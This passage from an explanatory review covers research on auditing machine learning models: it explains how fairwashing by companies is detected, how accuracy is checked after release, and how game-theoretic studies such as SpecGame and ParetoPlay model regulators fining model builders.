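The misleading explanation shows no gap between men and women. It matches the real decision for 86% of people, compared with 90% for the honest one, so its overall accuracy would not raise much suspicion. But its errors favour women and count against men, whereas the honest explanation makes errors at the same rate for both. FRAUD-Detect measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and flags the explanation if the result exceeds a threshold. The auditor needs the customers' data, the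 decisions they received and the ability to query the explanation, but not access to the bank's model.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the method on census income, bank marketing and COMPAS data, with four types of complex model and two types of explanation. The divergence rose as they made the fairwashing more severe. In one COMPAS test, halving the gap that the explanation showed quadrupled the divergence.

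They also proved that fairwashing, in the sense of an explanation that understates unfairness, is impossible to eliminate while the underlying model is unfair. If T is the percentage in the first row of the table and F the percentage in the second, and both are equal across groups, then:

gap in the explanation = (T − F) × gap in the model

For the honest explanation, this is (0.9 − 0.1) × 20, or 16 percentage points instead of 20. An auditor can still detect deception, but because honest errors also cause understatement, the threshold has to be just above the level those errors would produce. Deception that stays below that level will go unnoticed.

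How much unfairness a company can hide depends heavily on the detector's threshold. One COMPAS model had a gap of 21.4 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.2, a company that knew about the detector could pass the test with an accurate explanation that showed no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points, so it could still hide half the unfairness.

An auditor who knows which groups customers belong to and what decisions they received can calculate the approval gap between those groups without the company's explanations. FRAUD-Detect adds evidence that the company's account of its model is misleading, which matters if a law requires honest explanations. Neither calculation represents all customers if only those with a grievance come forward.

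*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), by other researchers, instead looks for inconsistencies between two sources of data. On census income data, its method detected one manipulation technique 80% of the time and another 57% of the time, so it would still miss many cases.

### Accuracy after release

Even when everyone is honest, a model can fail because its users differ from the people in the test data. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may not learn the correct diagnoses for months, so it cannot count the model's errors in the meantime. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to test whether accuracy has fallen when the correct answers are unavailable. The method combines weak signals from many records in one statistical test, an idea borrowed from dataset inference.

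The provider first sets aside labelled data that it hasn't used for training or testing. For each record, it calculates 12 signals from the model's output, such as the model's confidence in its top answer and the difference in confidence between its top two answers. It then trains a simple estimator to predict from these signals whether the model is right. The provider can average these predictions over any set of records to estimate the model's accuracy on that set without knowing the correct answers.

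Next, the filter compares the average for the user's data, μ_user, with the average for the test data, μ_test. The user chooses a margin m, the largest acceptable fall in accuracy. The filter starts from the assumption that the model is unsuitable:

μ_user < μ_test − m

It returns "suitable" only if the data provide strong evidence against this, and otherwise "inconclusive". Suppose the estimated accuracy is 90% on a very large test set and 88% on the user's data. A margin of 5 points sets the limit at 85%, so the estimate for the user's data is 3 points above it. If the estimates for individual records have a standard deviation of 20 points, then 200 records are enough for a "suitable" result at the usual 5% significance level, but 50 are not.

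Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite images, online comments and microscope images of cells. For the satellite images, they ran nearly 29,000 trials with a margin of zero. The filter never approved the model in the about 8,400 trials where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, but it made some mistakes when the fall was smaller. On images from different periods and regions, it gave the right answer 92% of the time and approved about 2% of the cases it should not have. The results are good, but the trials were far from independent because they reused 46 slices of data and three trained models.

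The main weakness is the estimator, which has learned from the provider's data and may be wrong about the user's. If a model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of image, the filter could approve it. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the provider occasionally collect a small labelled sample from a user and correct the margin:

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user

Here Δ is how much the estimator overstates accuracy. If the estimator is correct on the test data but 4 points too high on the user's data, a 5-point margin shrinks to 1 point. The mathematical limit on false approvals depends on knowing these errors. The experiments did not use the correction, so their low error rates on these datasets do not guarantee low rates on others.

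The filter works only for classifiers, and only when the inputs have changed but the correct answer for any given input has not. It also measures average accuracy, so a model could pass while doing badly for a small group of patients. Pouget and colleagues suggest a variant that compares accuracy between groups. The filter relies on both provider and user to supply representative data, so it is better suited to a hospital choosing a model than to a regulator investigating a company that may try to deceive it.

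## Regulation when companies and regulators want different things

A company that faces an audit has to decide how much accuracy to give up to pass. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of machine learning governance, argued that researchers should therefore study regulation as a game between parties with different goals. Yaghini was one of five students who contributed equally to the survey, and Papernot was the senior author.

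They distinguish six parties. The end user relies on the system, the model owner sets the requirements, the model builder trains the model and the data collector supplies the data. Adversaries try to disrupt the system, and a regulator or other trusted arbitrator checks compliance and settles disputes. One company may play several of these roles.

In their hypothetical example, a regulator requires a privacy budget below 10 and a demographic parity gap below 10 percentage points. The model owner sets its own targets and commissions two builders, who compete for the contract without seeing each other's models. The owner accepts one model, and the regulator then checks it. The regulator can fine the owner in proportion to how far the model exceeds the limits, or offer a tax break for a model that is fairer than the rules require. The process then repeats, so the regulator can revise the rules.

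How easily a regulator can check a model's privacy depends on its access. In what the survey calls an internal audit, the auditor can read the model's code and training logs, while in an external audit it can only query the model. Software for private training keeps a running total of the privacy budget, so an auditor with the logs can look it up, whereas testing a finished model's privacy takes a lot of computation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not solve their game, but they urged other researchers to study games with several parties, separate goals and imperfect information.

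### SpecGame

In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024), Yaghini, Liu and colleagues took up a smaller version of the problem. They argued that most research on trustworthy machine learning, including their own FairPATE paper, assumes that one decision-maker controls everything. In that paper, they had proposed that officials choose a model from the Pareto frontier. But officials do not train the models, and a builder who prefers another point on the frontier has no reason to deliver the one the officials chose.

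SpecGame has a model builder, a fairness regulator and a privacy regulator. In the version where the regulators lead, each round runs as follows. The fairness regulator announces the largest gap it will accept, γ, and the privacy regulator announces the largest privacy budget, ε. The builder trains and releases a model. The regulators then estimate the model's actual gap, γ̂, and privacy budget, ε̂, and each has a loss equal to the excess over its limit:

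ℓ_fair = max(0, γ̂ − γ)

ℓ_priv = max(0, ε̂ − ε)

Each regulator fines the builder in proportion to this excess, at penalty rates C_fair and C_priv. The builder wants to minimise its error plus the fines:

ℓ_build = error + λ_priv · C_priv · ℓ_priv + λ_fair · C_fair · ℓ_fair

The weights λ_priv and λ_fair, known only to the builder, convert fines into units of error, so they express how much accuracy the builder would give up to avoid a fine. The game repeats indefinitely, and players care less about later rounds than about the next one. The risk of losing customers after a watchdog's report could have the same effect as a monetary fine.

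### How large a fine has to be

An example with partly invented numbers shows how the penalty rate works. The privacy limit is ε = 3, and a model that meets it has an error rate of 20%. A model at ε = 8 would cut the error rate by 6 percentage points, to 14%. Yaghini and colleagues estimated λ_priv at 0.01 on two datasets of faces. With that value and a penalty rate of 1, the excess of 5 adds 0.05 to the builder's loss, which is less than the 0.06 it gains in accuracy, so the builder does better to break the limit. At a rate of 2, the penalty adds 0.10, and the builder does better to comply. The break-even rate is 0.06 / 0.05, or 1.2.

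However, the builder can also break the limit by a smaller amount. The early steps away from strict privacy often bring the largest gains in accuracy, so a model at ε = 4 might already have an error rate of 17%. The builder's total losses would then be:

| Model | Error | Loss at rate 1 | Loss at rate 2 | Loss at rate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 3 (complies) | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ε = 4 | 17% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
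| ε = 8 | 14% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

A rate of 2 deters the large violation but not the small one. The rate must be above 3 to deter both, because the first unit of extra privacy budget is worth 3 percentage points of accuracy, and a unit of excess counts for only 1 point under λ_priv.

The estimate of 0.01 is open to question. Yaghini and colleagues compared models that were equally fair but differed in privacy, and assumed that the builder would be indifferent between them at a penalty rate of 1. This makes λ_priv the average accuracy gained per unit of privacy budget, about 1 percentage point. That figure depends on the data and the training method, and does not measure how much a particular company minds being fined. If a company earned so much from extra accuracy that its true weight was 0.005, the break-even rate in the two-model example would double to 2.4.

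### ParetoPlay

Yaghini and colleagues simulated the game with an algorithm called ParetoPlay. Searching for Nash equilibria takes too much computation in general, and some of them are wasteful, in that both the builder and a regulator could do better. ParetoPlay avoids such outcomes by keeping everyone on the Pareto frontier:

1. Before the game, train many models with different fairness and privacy settings, and calculate the frontier from the results. All players receive it.
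2. The regulators choose their limits from the frontier.
3. The builder changes both settings a little, in the direction that most reduces its error plus fines.
4. Each regulator in turn chooses its penalty rate and moves its own setting in the direction that reduces the violation.
5. After every move, train a new model at the new settings, add the result to the pool and recalculate the frontier. This corrects errors that arise because the players estimate the results of settings that nobody has yet tried.
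6. Repeat from step 3, with smaller changes each time, until the settings stop moving.

The shared frontier works like a traffic light. A driver stops at a red light because the drivers on the other road have a green one and will go. Following the signal is each driver's best choice as long as the others follow it too. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and Yaghini and colleagues offer a proof that ParetoPlay reaches one. They reason that a builder gains nothing by submitting a model off the frontier, since the regulators train their own models and will find a better one to replace it.

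The players can do this without identical data. If a regulator and a builder each have enough examples from the same source, such as photographs of the same population, they should calculate similar frontiers. On this account, they can coordinate because they are both measuring the same phenomenon.

Two features of the algorithm make the results harder to apply to real regulation. In step 4, the regulators change the model's settings directly, as a stand-in for the effect of their penalties, but a real regulator can only threaten a fine and wait. The convergence argument also assumes that the players' steps could add up to any distance. In the experiments, each step was a third smaller than the last, so the total was only about three times the first step, and the players may have stopped before reaching an equilibrium.

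### What the simulations found

Yaghini and colleagues ran the game with two training methods. They used FairPATE to train models that predict gender from faces in the UTKFace and FairFace datasets, and models that detect smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They used DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a method by other researchers, to train models that recognise handwritten digits. They started each experiment from five different pairs of limits.

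They first removed the penalties, to imitate a regulator who picks the best point on the frontier and expects the builder to comply. The builder's models met the limits at first but drifted away from them, and all four games ended with either the fairness or the privacy limit violated. For the digits, fairness improved beyond what the regulator had asked. The fairness measure there was how unevenly private training reduces accuracy across groups, so the builder could improve both accuracy and fairness by weakening privacy.

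These results illustrate the argument more than they test it, because a simulated builder that cares only about accuracy and faces no fine will necessarily ignore the limits. The argument is still a fair objection to publishing an ideal trade-off without considering who will carry it out.

The next experiment was about who moves first. On UTKFace, with both penalty rates at 3, a game in which the builder led gave these average results, compared with one in which the regulators led:

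| Measure | Change when the builder leads |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 percentage points higher |
| Share of queries answered | 5 percentage points higher |
| Gap between groups | 2 percentage points larger |
| Privacy budget (ε) | 4 higher |

The change in privacy is by far the most serious, because raising ε by 4 makes the factor by which one person's data can change an outcome's probability about 55 times larger. An earlier workshop version, *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini et al., 2023), gave the result as a ratio, with a privacy guarantee 3.76 times worse than required if regulators did not act first. Yaghini et al. advise regulators to announce their limits before companies release models.

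This advice is sensible, but the size of the advantage is partly due to the algorithm. Whoever leads chooses the starting point, and the steps shrink so quickly that no player can later move far from it. In a real market, a regulator with lasting powers could keep pressing a company for years.

Other experiments varied the penalty rates. A privacy rate of 1.5 and a fairness rate of 3 ended the fairness violations and kept privacy violations low, without reducing accuracy. But the model answered fewer queries, and a lower fairness rate would have let it answer up to 8% more. Very high privacy rates sometimes backfired, especially alongside a low fairness rate, raising privacy budgets by 0.25 on average.

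Regulators could also guess the rates and then adjust them. With both rates at 1, many games ended with a gap about 6 percentage points over the limit. Raising both rates to 3 removed these violations but made some privacy violations larger. Raising the privacy rate to 4.5 removed the remaining privacy violations. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that regulators can enforce their limits without knowing the builder's private weights.

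### What regulators need to know

Raising a fine until violations stop works only if the regulator can detect them. To test this, Yaghini and colleagues gave the regulators one dataset, FairFace, and the builder another, UTKFace. The builder's model was about 2% more accurate than the regulators' own, but the game followed a similar course on both datasets and generally stayed within the limits.

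An appendix describes a case in which regulation failed to keep the builder's model within the fairness limit. At the privacy level that the game had reached, models trained on FairFace could not exceed the limit on the fairness gap, however loose their fairness settings. The regulators therefore saw no violation and imposed no fine, while the builder kept loosening its own model's fairness settings until the model broke the limit on UTKFace. Yaghini and colleagues say this can happen whenever a regulator sets a limit close to the largest gap that its own data can produce.

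In *Trustworthy ML Regulation as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2025), Yaghini, Liu, Magnuson, Dullerud and Papernot found that regulators who lack access to a company's data and training can over-regulate companies that obey the law, lowering accuracy by 1% to 7% on three image datasets.

The regulator does not have the company's data and cannot observe how the company trained its model. Economists would call the first problem hidden information and the second hidden action. A regulator can reduce the first by collecting data that better resemble the company's. To address the second, it needs a secure record of the training run, which the 2021 version of proof-of-learning did not provide.

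Under SpecGame's formulas, a mistaken measurement can hurt an honest company. Suppose the fairness limit is 5 percentage points and a lender's true gap is 4, but the regulator measures 8 on its own data. With a fairness penalty rate of 3 and Yaghini and colleagues' estimate of 0.3 for λ_fair, the apparent excess of 3 points adds 0.3 × 3 × 0.03, or 0.027, to the lender's loss. The lender would give up as much as 2.7 percentage points of accuracy to avoid this undeserved fine. If the regulator measured correctly, the lender would face no penalty at any rate. High penalty rates are therefore most dangerous when the regulator knows least, and a regulator following the 2024 method might raise them in just those cases.

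The 2025 finding undermines the suggestion that the difference in data matters little as long as both sides study the same task, though it does not refute the weaker claim that regulators can enforce limits with their own data. FairFace and UTKFace both contain faces, but FairFace was built to be balanced by race and sorts people into seven racial groups, while UTKFace uses five. A bank's customers may differ from a regulator's sample in similar ways. Together, the two papers imply that a regulator with poor data would miss violations at some companies and impose unnecessary costs on others.

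Privacy is harder for a regulator to measure than fairness. A regulator can calculate a demographic parity gap from only the company's decisions and its customers' group membership. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so the same finished model could have come from a private procedure or a non-private one. Yaghini and colleagues acknowledge that estimating ε from outside is nearly impossible. SpecGame assumes that the privacy regulator can do it somehow, and in the simulations the players know the setting because they share it. The reduction of 4 in ε is therefore an estimate of what regulators could achieve with accurate information about privacy, which in practice would probably require access to the company's training logs.

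### Evidence beyond image classifiers

All of these experiments used fairly small image models, and none involved lending or diagnosis. Yaghini and colleagues found that the frontier differs between tasks, and they warn that rules based on age classification might be ineffective or too strict for gender classification. The confidence intervals cover only different starting limits for the same few tasks, so they don't show how the results would vary across industries.

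Unlike a real company, the simulated builder also has no competitors and cannot leave the market, even though Yaghini and colleagues argue against excessive fines because these might drive builders away. In his undergraduate work on phone networks, Yaghini and his co-authors formally required that nobody lose by joining. SpecGame has no such condition, so its simulations cannot show at what point a company would withdraw its product.

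*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), by the economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, provides better evidence about a real market. It also treats regulation as a principal-agent problem, but here the regulator is limited because it cannot fully understand the lender's complex model and sees only a simple description of it, based on a few key variables. The regulator can require a simple model that it fully understands, or allow a complex one and set conditions on the description.

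They tested these options with credit records, training a complex model on more than 200,000 borrowers and over 500 features. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Requiring a simple model reduced this gap by only 1 point and made predictions considerably worse. When the regulator used a general description of the model's average behaviour, the gap fell to 0.9 points. A targeted description, based on the variables most closely related to differences between groups, brought it close to zero, and the model still predicted risk well.

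Blattner and colleagues conclude that regulators should design their audits around their specific conflict with the company. Full transparency is better only if the regulator's preferred model is easier to describe than the disagreement between the two sides, which usually means that the disagreement is very large or that simple models lose little accuracy.

This supports Yaghini's general position, since the results depend on treating the lender and the regulator as separate parties. It is also more encouraging for regulators than the 2025 paper, because a small amount of well-chosen information was nearly enough to close the gap. The two results are compatible. The regulator in Blattner and colleagues' paper knows what it is looking for and can choose which variables to examine, so the lender cannot offer a flattering explanation, as in fairwashing. But a regulator cannot learn a model's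 privacy budget from a description of its predictions, however well targeted.

Another approach is to make the company supply the missing evidence. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) also starts from the gap between what companies and regulators know, and shows that regulators can build workable rules from testing by betting. In this technique, a tester places imaginary bets against a claim, and large winnings count as evidence that the claim is false. If the claim is that a model breaks the rules, the company has to win those bets before it can release the model. An honest company with plenty of data should usually succeed, but a small one might fail because it has too few records to prove its case.
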